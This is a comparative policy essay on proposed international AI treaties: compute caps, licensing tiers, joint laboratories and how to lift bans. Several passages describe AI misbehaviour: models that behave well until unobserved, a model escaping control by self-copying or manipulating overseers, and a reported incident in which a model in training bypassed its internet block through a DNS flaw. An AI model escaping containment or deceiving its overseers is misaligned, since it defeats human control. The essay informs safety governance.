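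Kokotajlo wants a pause lasting years because testing can't reveal every failure. A capable system with the wrong goals might behave well until it no longer had to. He doubts human researchers could solve alignment in a decade on their own. He thinks a billion trustworthy AI researchers working at 100 times human speed might do it in a few years, but someone would first have to make them trustworthy.

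The date of 2040 isn't a deadline. If alignment remains unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely. But Alexander gives several reasons for not planning a much longer one:

- Agreements break down. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted only a few years in full.
- A secret project might catch up if it had more than a decade.
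- As MIRI also warns, better chips and algorithms could eventually make dangerous training possible on clusters too small to find.
- Other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, continue while people wait for AI that might help prevent them.

The governments would also limit economic growth to prevent one country from overwhelming the other. In Alexander's example, if America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, America would gain a ninefold advantage within ten years. Plan A would use tradable compute permits to cap growth at one doubling a year. In the scenario, American output grows by a little over 80% a year from 2033. The review *plan a by ai 2040* considers this too high and guesses 30 to 60%, at which rate the limit would hardly matter.

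### What needs a licence

Plan A licenses chips and buildings more clearly than it licenses training. The table combines Alexander's and Kokotajlo's accounts.

| Activity | Rule | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Buying AI chips | Licensed customers only | The United States and China, which control supply jointly |
| Running a data centre with AI chips | Licence and foreign audits | Presumably the host government, with the other country's auditors checking |
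| Training a model below the ceiling | No international licence | The developer's national regulator |
| Using a disputed training method | Legal until governments ban it | National regulators, then the two presidents |
| Training a model above the ceiling | Forbidden | The two governments, which can only raise the ceiling together |

Plan A's inspectors check that a data centre is following the rules and leave the choice of projects to companies and national regulators. A company with space in a licensed data centre could therefore start a training run without asking any international body, although its own government might require approval. Under MIRI's proposal, inspectors approve individual runs.

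The ceiling is the closest thing Plan A has to an upper tier. Like ControlAI's ban on superintelligence, it depends on knowing what a model can do before the model exists. Plan A would make training public so that outsiders could object during a run, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### Slowing down or stopping

According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan is based on the premise that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. Scher and colleagues at MIRI also expect development to resume once it can proceed without catastrophic risk. They would freeze general capabilities well before AI matched human experts, whereas Plan A calls for building expert-level AI and using it to do the safety research.

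That makes Plan A more dangerous if the precautions fail. A data centre full of expert-level systems with the wrong goals is a hazard the MIRI agreement would avoid altogether. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt Plan A, and compares this to Russian roulette. He prefers the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

MIRI's plan would ban publishing much more efficient training methods, whereas Plan A would require it. Some readers objected that researchers would eventually publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Supporters reply that Plan A tries to slow such discoveries. Governments would steer companies towards larger training runs instead of better algorithms, because a secret project can copy an algorithm but not a data centre. Companies would also gain less from discoveries they had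 to publish.

This reply assumes that regulators can discourage better algorithms while everyone can read about them, which is hard to believe over a decade. On the other hand, a secret project may be less of a threat under Plan A than under a halt, because its models would have to compete with powerful systems that everyone else already had. Under a long halt, a project that made steady progress in secret could end up well ahead of the rest of the world.

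### Objections since July 2026

The main objection in the forum critique is that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes between governments. The plan explains how each country could cripple the other's economy, but before that point leaders can only bargain and threaten, as they do in the 2031 example. The critic argues that international agreements exist to replace such bargaining with rules, and that governments would hesitate to sign a deal without those rules.

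A co-author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, and argued that even loosely organised bargaining, with research in the open, would improve on the present situation. That may be true, but it doesn't address the point about signing. A government that signed would be exchanging an uncertain danger from AI for the definite danger of a rival able to destroy its data centres.

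The critic added that this power would deter cheating less well than nuclear weapons deter attack. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree for months about whether a training run was dangerous. A country could also use the threat for other purposes. China might gain by destroying both countries' data centres if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's.

It is also unclear whether both governments would want the deal. Plan A predicts that China would sign because it is behind and fears falling further behind. The critic estimates the American lead at about eight months, doubts that China would see this as fatal, and points to China's lead in batteries, robots and electricity. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that the terms most attractive to Beijing, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch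 up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. Better verification wouldn't resolve that conflict. The METR employee likes the transparency rule but concedes that it would nearly wipe out the value of companies' trade secrets and give up much of America's lead. He or she expects governments to settle for third-party audits.

The critic and the author disagreed more sharply about privacy. The critic warned that if most of the economy ran on AI in monitored data centres, governments could read almost anything, and that they could easily drop the privacy rules later because the rest of the plan doesn't depend on them. The author answered that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives, which would have fewer companies and less public knowledge of how they train their models. The author also said that Plan A would still work if far more computing ran without records and if companies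 could keep releasing open-weight models, which the scenario bans. These are large concessions, since the changes would remove some of the plan's most intrusive features.

The day after Plan A came out, Semafor's *View* column compared it to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed, and suggested that the prospect of rapid growth might persuade people better than fear. Kokotajlo said that the aim was careful analysis, not persuasion, and hoped that others would write a more compelling version. By late July he had changed his mind about the order of events, and he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects an American slowdown to slow China too, because Chinese developers build largely on American advances.

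## The same training runs under each blueprint

Plan A, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty and the framework convention of Cass-Beggs and co-authors give no compute figures for training. Each of the other blueprints names at least one threshold, so a developer could look up roughly what it would require of a planned run.

The table below does this for four runs. The smallest, 5×10²² FLOP, would take 1,000 H100s about a day at the speed implied by Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4. The next two are about the size of the runs that trained GPT-4 and Grok 4. The largest, 2×10²⁷ FLOP, is hypothetical, though a run that size may already have happened unreported, since developers no longer publish their figures. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run in the table, four times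 the size of Grok 4's, would follow about ten months after it.

The table is based on a private company training a new general-purpose model from scratch on human-written text. It uses each draft's starting figures. The treaty in the first row is from Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023).

| Blueprint | 5×10²² FLOP | 2×10²⁵ FLOP (about GPT-4) | 5×10²⁶ FLOP (about Grok 4) | 2×10²⁷ FLOP |
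|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | Middle tier: allowed with safeguards; national regulator | Top tier: banned for everyone | Banned for everyone | Banned for everyone |
| MAGIC, in Miotti and Hausenloy and colleagues | Below the cap; no figure for the lower threshold | Top tier: MAGIC only | MAGIC only | MAGIC only |
| TAISC | Bottom tier: free | Middle tier: joint laboratory only | Top tier: banned for everyone | Banned for everyone |
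| MIRI agreement, by Scher and colleagues | Middle tier: allowed if American and Chinese inspectors both approve | Top tier: banned unless the coalition makes an exception | Banned, with the same exception | Banned, with the same exception |
| Trager and colleagues | Free | Licence from national regulator | Licence from national regulator | Licence from national regulator |
| ControlAI | Safety case, but no training licence | Licence from national regulator | Licence from national regulator | Licence from national regulator |
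| *Keep the Future Human* | No duty based on compute | RT-1 if it resembles GPT-4: company registers the run | RT-3 if strong in all three traits: national authority must approve; otherwise company registers | RT-4: banned until states jointly lift the cap |
| Belfield | Free | No approval needed to start | Notification, later approval by national regulator | Notification, later approval by national regulator |
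| Stauffacher | Outside the treaty | Outside the treaty | Perhaps covered; no licence | Covered if well beyond the state of the art; no licence |

The blueprints disagree most about the GPT-4-sized run. Under Belfield's regime, a company could start it without telling anyone. Under ControlAI's brief, the company would need a licence from its own government, and under MIRI's agreement, the run would be illegal. TAISC would allow it only at the joint laboratory.

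The largest run would be illegal for a private company under five of the nine schemes. Under ControlAI's brief or Trager and colleagues' scheme, a single government could approve it, although ControlAI's four prohibitions might stop it. Other countries would have no vote, even though a dangerous model could harm them.

The caps that apply to everyone range from 10²⁴ FLOP in the treaty and MIRI's agreement to 10²⁷ in Aguirre's, a thousandfold difference. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run at MIRI's cap would cost around a million dollars. A run at Aguirre's cap might cost about a billion, since it would use twice as much compute as Grok 4's training run, which cost $490 million by Epoch AI's estimate.

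The drafts are hard to rank by strictness from their caps alone. TAISC bars companies from training at 10²³ FLOP, a lower threshold than in any other draft, but it places no restrictions on the smallest run. Under MIRI's agreement, inspectors from two governments would monitor that run. TAISC also lets its laboratory use 25 times as much compute as Miotti and Wasil would allow anyone.

### Limits on totals and limits on speed

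Several drafts limit both the size of a training run and the speed of a cluster or a running model. Dividing the size limit by the speed limit gives the time a cluster running at the speed limit would need to reach the size limit. For limits that count chips, the table uses the H100's rated speed of 9.9×10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

| Draft and purpose | Total (FLOP) | Speed | Time to reach the total |
|---|---|---|---|
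| *Keep the Future Human*, caps | 10²⁷ | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 116 days |
| *Keep the Future Human*, reporting | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 116 days |
| ControlAI, licences | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 3.2 years |
| MIRI, ban | 10²⁴ | 16 H100s | 2 years |
| MIRI, monitoring | 10²² | 16 H100s | 1 week |
| Trager and colleagues, licences | 10²⁴ | 1,000 high-end chips | 12 days |

Aguirre's two pairs fit the few months that a large training run takes. But his speed cap applies to a model in use, not to the cluster that trains it. A company with a cluster ten times faster than the cap could legally train a model with just under 10²⁷ FLOP in less than 12 days. It would then have to run the finished model within the cap.

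ControlAI's speed threshold is much lower relative to its total-compute threshold. To finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, a developer would need about 1.2×10¹⁸ FLOP/s, nearly 12 times the speed at which a data centre needs a licence. A data centre at the licensing threshold would take about 158 years to repeat Grok 4's training. The compute licence therefore covers many clusters that are far too slow to carry out a frontier run on their own.

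MIRI's estimate that a training run would take two years to reach the ban threshold assumes the chips run at full rated speed. At the speed implied by the Grok 4 figures, the run would take about three and a half years. MIRI says only that such a long run "might be detected", and admits that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably.

A fixed speed limit also covers ever smaller groups of chips as hardware improves. *Keep the Future Human* equates 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s, or only about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, worth $5 million. Part of that tenfold gain probably comes from counting less precise operations, so a regulator would first have to decide which precision the limit refers to.

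### How fast a fixed threshold loses its meaning

Limits on total training compute have the reverse problem, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of performance falls to a third each year. A model that would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP in March 2025, when Aguirre proposed that cap, would then take about 1.5×10²⁶ in December 2026. If the compute needed falls to a sixth each year, the model would take about 4×10²⁵, roughly twice GPT-4's training compute.

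Researchers disagree about how fast algorithms improve. Pistillo and colleagues cite research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, from a 2024 study. MIRI uses threefold a year but says that newer data suggest a much faster trend.

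*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate that a year of better algorithms is worth multiplying training compute by about six. It places models on a single scale of capability and separates the part of each score that training compute explains from the part it doesn't. Among the leading models, the unexplained part rose by 0.297 units a year. Multiplying compute by about 2.7 (the constant *e*) adds 0.168 units, so the yearly gain equals a compute increase of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six times. For the models with the best algorithms instead of the highest capability, the central estimate is nine, with a range of 3 to 40.

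| Yearly improvement | Origin of the rate | Compute needed in December 2026 to match 10²⁷ FLOP in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1× (none) | Lowest estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 10²⁷ |
| 2× | Low end of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 3×10²⁶ |
| 3× | MIRI's working figure | 1.5×10²⁶ |
| 6× | Central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4×10²⁵ |
| 9× | Same paper, models with the best algorithms | 2×10²⁵ |
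| 50× | Highest of the paper's main estimates | 10²⁴ |

The extreme estimates are probably wrong, but even those in the middle of the table pose a problem for a treaty drafter. The thousandfold gap between the lowest and highest caps equals a little over six years of progress at a threefold annual rate, and less than four years at a sixfold rate. On the most extreme estimate, a run at MIRI's cap could match what Aguirre's cap originally allowed after 21 months.

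Algorithmic progress may not have a single rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an earlier estimate, that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient over a decade, with tests of individual innovations. For models on the scale of 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the innovations tested together made training only about eight times more efficient. The gains were much larger with more compute. At 2023 levels of compute, the switch from an older type of network to the transformer accounted for 72% of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale, and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for most of the rest.

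This would make a fixed yearly adjustment risky, because the threshold could be needlessly strict for several years and then far too loose after one discovery. But if small runs gain less from new algorithms than large ones, a low cap may stay effective for longer than these estimates suggest. This is only a possibility, since the experiments used far less compute than any of the proposed caps would allow.

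The date of a proposal matters when comparing caps, because training methods become more efficient over time. Miotti and Wasil proposed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in November 2023, and MIRI proposed the same figure two years later. If efficiency improved threefold each year, a training run at MIRI's cap could match one of 9×10²⁴ FLOP using 2023 methods. If it improved sixfold each year, the run could match one of 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP, well above the total used to train GPT-4.

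### Which way to move the thresholds

Most drafters who want a cap expect to lower it. Miotti's summary of the treaty says its thresholds "will need to be lowered over time". The treaty mentions better algorithms and new prompting techniques. Prompting techniques are ways of phrasing a request, and better ones can improve a finished model without further training.

To keep pace with a threefold yearly improvement, states would have to cut the treaty's cap from 10²⁴ to about 1.1×10²³ FLOP within two years. A sixfold yearly improvement would require a cut to 2.8×10²² FLOP. At the sixfold rate, the danger threshold would fall from 10²¹ to 2.8×10¹⁹ FLOP over the same period, and a single H100 would reach that in about 14 hours. Falling thresholds would eventually bring ordinary researchers under the treaty's rules.

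MIRI would try to keep the threshold steady by restricting research on algorithms. But its researchers imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years after they wrote, and algorithms would keep improving until then. If efficiency tripled each year, a training run at the 10²⁴ FLOP cap would by then match a run of 3×10²⁴ to 9×10²⁴ FLOP using the methods known when they wrote. MIRI calls its choice of cap "a gamble" that 10²⁴ FLOP won't be enough to build superintelligence.

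Scaling laws can't settle the question, because they hold algorithms and data quality constant. MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible if the research restrictions worked. Governments would then have better evidence for setting the cap, but only after agreeing to it.

Dalrymple's 2023 draft would instead raise its limit slightly each day, to prevent a sudden jump when a pause ends. An increase of 0.1% a day, for example, would add up to 44% in a year. Belfield's threshold would also rise. The agency in *Keep the Future Human* could lower its cap, but could raise it only if that was safe.

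A compute threshold meant to hold capability at a given level has to fall as algorithms improve, while one meant to pick out the few largest training runs has to rise as those runs grow. If both start at 10²⁶ FLOP, frontier runs grow fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year, then after two years the first should be 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP and the second 2.5×10²⁷. The second would be 225 times higher, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes for long.

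The case for raising a filter is that society has time to adapt. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that responsible work at the frontier could help people develop safety practices and defences before many others can build similar models. This argument is reasonable for dangers that developers can fix, such as software vulnerabilities. It is weaker when there is no good defence, because raising the filter would let small developers build the same dangerous model a few years later with no oversight.

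### Distillation and heavy inference

Even a threshold that kept up with algorithmic progress would miss some ways of making a model stronger, such as distillation, which lets a small model benefit from the compute already used to train a larger one.

Suppose the company with the smallest run, 5×10²² FLOP, uses training data generated by Grok 4. Under the accounting rule in *Keep the Future Human*, the total includes Grok 4's own training and comes to slightly more than 5×10²⁶ FLOP. The run moves two columns to the right in the first table, and the company has to register it. The run stays in the first column under Miotti and Wasil's treaty and MIRI's agreement, which have no such rule. A cap would stop companies from training stronger models to generate data, but they could still train on data from large models that already exist.

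Existing law takes a middle course. Pistillo and colleagues note that estimates of training compute usually cover only the final main run, whereas the EU's AI Act also counts compute spent on fine-tuning and on generating artificial data. In the distillation example, the Act's wording would include the compute used to produce Grok 4's answers but doesn't clearly include the compute used to train Grok 4. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have treated a fine-tuned model as new if the fine-tuning took more than 3×10²⁵ FLOP.

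A limit on training compute does not easily cover inference. Pistillo and colleagues point out that a popular model can use several orders of magnitude more compute in operation than it did in training. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that MIRI would normally allow, could use that much again in under three hours on a cluster running at Aguirre's speed limit. Using this compute for millions of unrelated conversations would not make the model more capable, but using it on one hard problem may let the model find a solution that it would otherwise miss. Of these drafts, only Aguirre's limits how fast a model runs.

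Developers can also use inference to produce training data, by having a model attempt a problem thousands of times, keeping the best answers and training the next model on them. Scher and colleagues count reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, as part of a training run. A developer who generated the answers first and trained on them later could argue that only the training step counted towards the limit.

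## The most capable tier: banned, licensed or reserved for a joint laboratory

Drafters have to set the threshold for the top tier and decide whether anyone may build the systems in it. MIRI's agreement and Aguirre's compute cap would forbid everyone from building them, at least for now. MAGIC and GUARD are joint laboratories, each of which would be the only developer allowed to build them under its own proposal. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, Belfield's partnership and Plan A would allow them to be built under certain conditions.

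### A ban for everyone

A ban is the easiest rule to check. An inspector who finds a training run above the limit doesn't have to work out what the model can do. Nobody has to prove what the developer intended either, because MIRI's agreement treats unauthorised development that breaks its training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues compare their limit to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A numerical limit leaves governments less to dispute than a rule against "dangerous" bombs or models would.

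A ban also protects people if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that control is close to mathematically impossible, and compares it to running a company where everyone else works 100 times faster than you. He concedes in a footnote that the formal results behind this claim are less thorough than proofs in pure mathematics, and that a completely different design might have provable safety properties. Scher and colleagues claim only that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, can align such a system today. That claim is easier to defend and is enough to support a ban until someone can.

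The main objection to a ban is that it postpones the problem without solving it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. They prefer an internationally coordinated halt and rate its risks of war, misuse and loss of control as low, but call it "not a complete strategy". If the agreement collapsed before researchers had learned to control powerful AI, the race to build it would resume. One supporter of an approach like Plan A, commenting on MIRI's draft, said agreements of this kind often broke down in war games.

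Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement might fail and that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. They want governments to prepare for a halt lasting decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and leaders could always end it early. This is sensible, since extending a pause that everyone expected to end after five years would probably be harder than ending a long one early, but it doesn't make a long agreement more likely to survive.

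MIRI's exceptions for uses such as medicine make its ban harder to check, because an inspector who finds a large run also has to find out what it is for. Aguirre's cap avoids this problem by having no exceptions, but it also forbids some harmless models.

### One laboratory without competitors

A joint laboratory would let research on powerful systems continue without a race. Hausenloy and colleagues compare the situation to the switch to unleaded petrol, which couldn't compete with leaded petrol at first but improved and overtook it after governments restricted leaded. MAGIC's monopoly would give safer kinds of AI the same chance, because no company could outcompete them with a more powerful and less predictable model. The comparison is less informative about AI, though, because unleaded petrol already existed when governments stepped in, and nobody yet knows how to build the safer kind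 of AI.

A reader of Miotti and Wasil's treaty objected that training above the cap carries the same risk at MAGIC, the exempt joint laboratory, as anywhere else. The reader also argued that if training just above the cap is clearly safe, governments will want to do it for their own projects.

This leaves out how competition affects a developer's decisions. A company that stops after a worrying test may lose its market to a rival, while MAGIC could stop for years without that risk. The same training run would therefore be somewhat safer at MAGIC if its staff noticed the danger in time, but they might not. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, warns that a powerful model could escape human control before its training ends, by copying itself to other computers or by manipulating the people who oversee it. MAGIC's isolation from the internet would make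 copying harder but wouldn't prevent manipulation. TAISC would cap its joint laboratory as well, which lowers the risk but limits what the laboratory can learn about more powerful systems.

The second objection is that a joint laboratory would concentrate power in a few people. Miotti says that MAGIC would give the world democratic oversight of advanced AI, but most of the world would have to trust its small, secretive staff. Scher and colleagues warn that a handful of people at a private company might control a superintelligence, and the directors of a joint laboratory would be in the same position.

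Hastings-Woodhouse considers a project run by the US government and recommends preparing for an attempt to seize power from within it. She proposes safeguards including a board of technical experts legally empowered to refuse permission for a new model, and a way for technical staff as well as leaders to call an emergency pause. An international laboratory could adopt both, but her board would get its authority from Congress, and no comparable legislature governs an international laboratory.

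Governments outside the laboratory would also have reason to fear it. Aguirre writes that no existing institution could develop AGI without inviting immediate attack. Other countries would reason that the system threatened everyone if it was out of control, and its owner's adversaries if it was under control. He allows that governments might create a suitable multilateral institution, but sees no sign of one. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral host such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. That might reassure both countries, though a small host would struggle to protect the laboratory if either turned against it.

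The case for a joint laboratory therefore depends on the main rivals joining it. One reader of *A Narrow Path* described its core idea as a version of a Manhattan Project for AI, with a ban on competitors and more attention to international stability. Belfield's partnership, which includes American allies but not China, somewhat resembles the original Manhattan Project, which belonged to one side in a war. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of war, loss of control and permanent authoritarian rule as high under a purely American project. A partnership with allies would spread power more widely, but China would still have a reason to race against it.

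### Permission under conditions

A conditional licence keeps more of the benefits of AI than a halt does. Barnett and Scher list delayed benefits among the drawbacks of a halt, and under MIRI's agreement patients might wait decades for treatments that a more capable general model could help find. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, development would stop only after an audit found an unacceptable risk, so Barten expects even sceptical governments to find it easier to sign.

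Allowing more capable models could also help safety research. The Plan A supporter argued that such models would be better research assistants and would let scientists run experiments on the systems they are worried about. Scher and colleagues doubt this would work. The first human-level systems might be unable to solve alignment quickly, and building stronger ones to help would itself be dangerous. Researchers would also need AI assistants they could trust or, failing that, control. Neither side has much evidence, because the systems in question don't exist yet.

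The strongest objection to licensing is that the regulator will be under pressure to approve. Aguirre points out that once a developer has built a system at great cost, the pressure to use it is enormous. A regulator who refused to license a model that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train would impose a certain and visible loss to avoid a danger that might never appear. The regulator's own government might also want the model, for economic growth or to keep up with another country. Aguirre adds that AI companies often say they favour reasonable regulation but nearly always oppose particular proposals, and gives California's SB 1047 as an example.

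The blueprints also differ in what happens when officials do nothing. Under MIRI's agreement, a training run above the cap stays illegal, and a company that wanted a higher cap would have to persuade both the US and Chinese governments. Under the conditional treaty, training continues unless the institutes find an unacceptable risk, and a company would need to persuade only its own government to delay enforcing the finding. Plan A lies between the two, because companies may work freely up to a ceiling that the two governments can raise only together.

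Several of the safeguards that Hastings-Woodhouse recommends for a government project would also help a licensing body. She would separate the staff who estimate the risk of catastrophe from those who manage it, so that nobody assesses their own work. She would also require tests each time a project's effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a set factor. In the company policies she reviewed, OpenAI tests at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. A tenfold increase would therefore trigger three rounds of tests at OpenAI and one at each of the others. Frequent tests would let a regulator object before a company had spent most of its money, when refusing is easier.

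Licensing also allows several organisations to have very powerful systems at once. *New AI safety treaty paper out!* notes that safety would then depend on whether defenders could keep up with attackers, and that researchers have done little to find out. Scher and colleagues think some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, will always be cheaper to use than to defend against. In cyber security, defenders might eventually protect all critical systems, but attackers could do great damage before then. A regulator that judged each model separately could miss this danger and approve them all.

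More states would probably accept conditions than a ban or a joint laboratory. Aguirre would support *A Narrow Path* but thinks it needs more political will than his own graduated scheme. The Plan A supporter thought a shutdown would probably be harder to achieve than Plan A, but not obviously so. Plan A involves automating much of the economy, so a shutdown might appeal more to people who distrust technology. The reader who objected to MAGIC's exemption similarly argued that people will find it easier to accept that something is too dangerous for anyone to build than that a joint laboratory should build it because it is more responsible. These are guesses about public opinion, and a government with leading AI companies of its own might judge the options differently.

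### Who could lift a ban, and on what evidence

MIRI doesn't propose a permanent ban. Scher and colleagues want the agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, and they suggest several conditions for ending it:

- Alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in their field.
- Experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work.
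- Strong controls prevent the misuse and spread of powerful AI.
- A globally monitored project exists to develop AI with due caution.

World leaders might also want solutions to problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues leave the details open to debate.

A globally monitored project sounds much like MAGIC, so MIRI and the supporters of a joint laboratory disagree more about the order of events than about the goal. MIRI wants researchers to solve alignment before such a project builds anything more powerful, while Hausenloy and colleagues want the project to start now and help solve alignment.

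The table compares the provisions for lifting the main restrictions.

| Draft | Restriction | Who may lift it | Agreement needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, MIRI agreement | Compute cap | Executive Council | All members, at first the United States and China | Suggested conditions only |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Caps on compute and speed | International agency, in discussion with member states | No voting rule | That it is safe, "at say the level of provable safety guarantees" |
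| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | Compute cap | International agency, once it exists | Unclear how it would share power with states | Compelling evidence that the agency could build and deploy human-level AI safely |
| Miotti, *Taking control* | Limit on what MAGIC may build | MAGIC's researchers and world leaders | Apparently both groups | "Compelling affirmative evidence" of safety |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Ban on everyone except MAGIC | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
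| Dalrymple's rules | Ban on a particular run above the upper threshold | Expert board and the parties | Supermajority of the board and every party | Adequate safety mechanisms |
| Plan A | Ceiling on capabilities | United States and China | Both | For superintelligence, a solution to alignment |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Pause after a failed audit | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

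MIRI's proposed agreement has the clearest voting rule but no binding test for raising the cap. If the American and Chinese governments both wanted to raise it for economic reasons, they could do so without meeting any of the suggested conditions. They still couldn't legally build superintelligence, because Article 1 separately bans it. But the agreement defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and nobody could safely test whether a model met that definition.

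The agreement also makes it easier to grant an exception than to raise the cap permanently. An exception needs only the Director-General's approval and no veto. Safety evaluations are among the permitted exceptions, so safety researchers could in principle get permission to use far more compute while the cap stayed in place. This would answer part of the complaint that a ban stops useful research, but the same process would also let a series of exceptions weaken the ban without a formal decision to end it.

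Permanent reductions need both governments' agreement too. A better rule might let either government lower the cap but require both to raise it. Neither country could then block an urgent reduction, but a country that was behind in AI could hold back the leader.

*Keep the Future Human* sets a much higher standard of evidence. If the agency took "provable" literally, it might never lift the cap for today's neural networks, since Aguirre hopes for provable safety only from totally different methods. The essay is less clear about who decides. The agency and its members would set the limits, but Aguirre also wants humanity as a whole to decide whether to build more powerful and independent AI. The agreement would start with the United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips, so its first members couldn't claim to speak for everyone.

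The MAGIC plan includes two restrictions that could later be lifted, one on what the laboratory may build and one on everybody else. Miotti's paper covers lifting the first, but Hausenloy and colleagues don't say who would lift the second, or by what vote or test. Because MAGIC sets the thresholds in Miotti's version, it might be the one to decide whether to give up its own monopoly. Its staff would have the best evidence about whether others could safely do similar work, and the strongest interest in concluding that they couldn't.

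*A Narrow Path* plans for 20 years without superintelligence. A fixed term is easy to understand and gives researchers time, but they might need 10 years or 50, so reaching the end of the period wouldn't show that they had succeeded.

The Plan A supporter complained that MIRI has no good plan for ending its ban, because the restrictions would slow the research needed to end it. Another participant replied that an international body could decide once developers produced credible safety cases, and that people at that time would know more than anyone drafting rules today. The supporter answered that a body approving projects on the strength of safety cases would be running something very like Plan A. That seems right, since governments would need some kind of licensing system to leave a ban gradually. The regulators in that system would face the same pressure to approve projects.

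## Whether developers could meet the duties of the upper tiers

A licensing system allows frontier training only if some developer can meet its conditions. The upper tiers in the blueprints carry seven main duties, listed here from lightest to heaviest.

| Duty | Who bears it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notifying an authority of a large run | Developer; data centres report customers | Law in the EU |
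| Registration | Developer | Illinois requires a similar filing from 2027 |
| Security | Developer and data centre | Practised, with serious failures |
| Independent audit | Developer | Voluntary pilots; compulsory in Illinois from 2028 |
| Safety case | Mostly developer | Early versions for one stage of training |
| Approval before training | Developer | Inside companies only |
| Shutdown mechanism that nobody can remove | Developer, perhaps with the chip maker | Nobody has one |

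The drafts differ most on the safety case. Miotti wants proof that the risk of extinction is acceptably low, Aguirre would require a guarantee for the highest licensed tier, and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty leaves safety cases to the institutes' discretion. MIRI's draft has inspectors examine code and data but requires no safety case.

Firms that build products on someone else's model have few duties, the main exception being ControlAI's application licence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise expects the original developer, not downstream firms, to explain why a system is safe enough.

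### Paperwork and security

Developers can meet the two lightest duties by filing documents. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Under the engrossed text, which predates the signed law, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million may not develop, deploy or operate such a model in the state from January 2027 unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers normally send the state a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

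Security takes more work, and a licensing authority would have to check both the protection of a model's weights against theft and the measures that keep the model itself from escaping. Anthropic has delayed the main training phase of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect the weights better. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models look for ways to escape.

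A developer can take security seriously and still fail an inspection. OpenAI had already cut its models off from the internet when, on 20 September, a model in training got around the block. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, it exploited a flaw in how the company had configured DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

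### What auditors can examine

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this. Under the engrossed text, the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor sees unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the Act, and the developer publishes the audit report with redactions.

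The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act's rules on its safety framework, but the company writes that framework, including the thresholds at which it treats a capability as dangerous. A company with lax thresholds could therefore follow them and pass. An authority could use such an audit to check a licence holder's management, but not to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable.

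Evaluators embedded in the company could learn more about whether a developer could meet these duties. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei pledged in September 2026 to bring such evaluators into Anthropic, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. Amodei pledged to give them access like an employee's.

Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. It also cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

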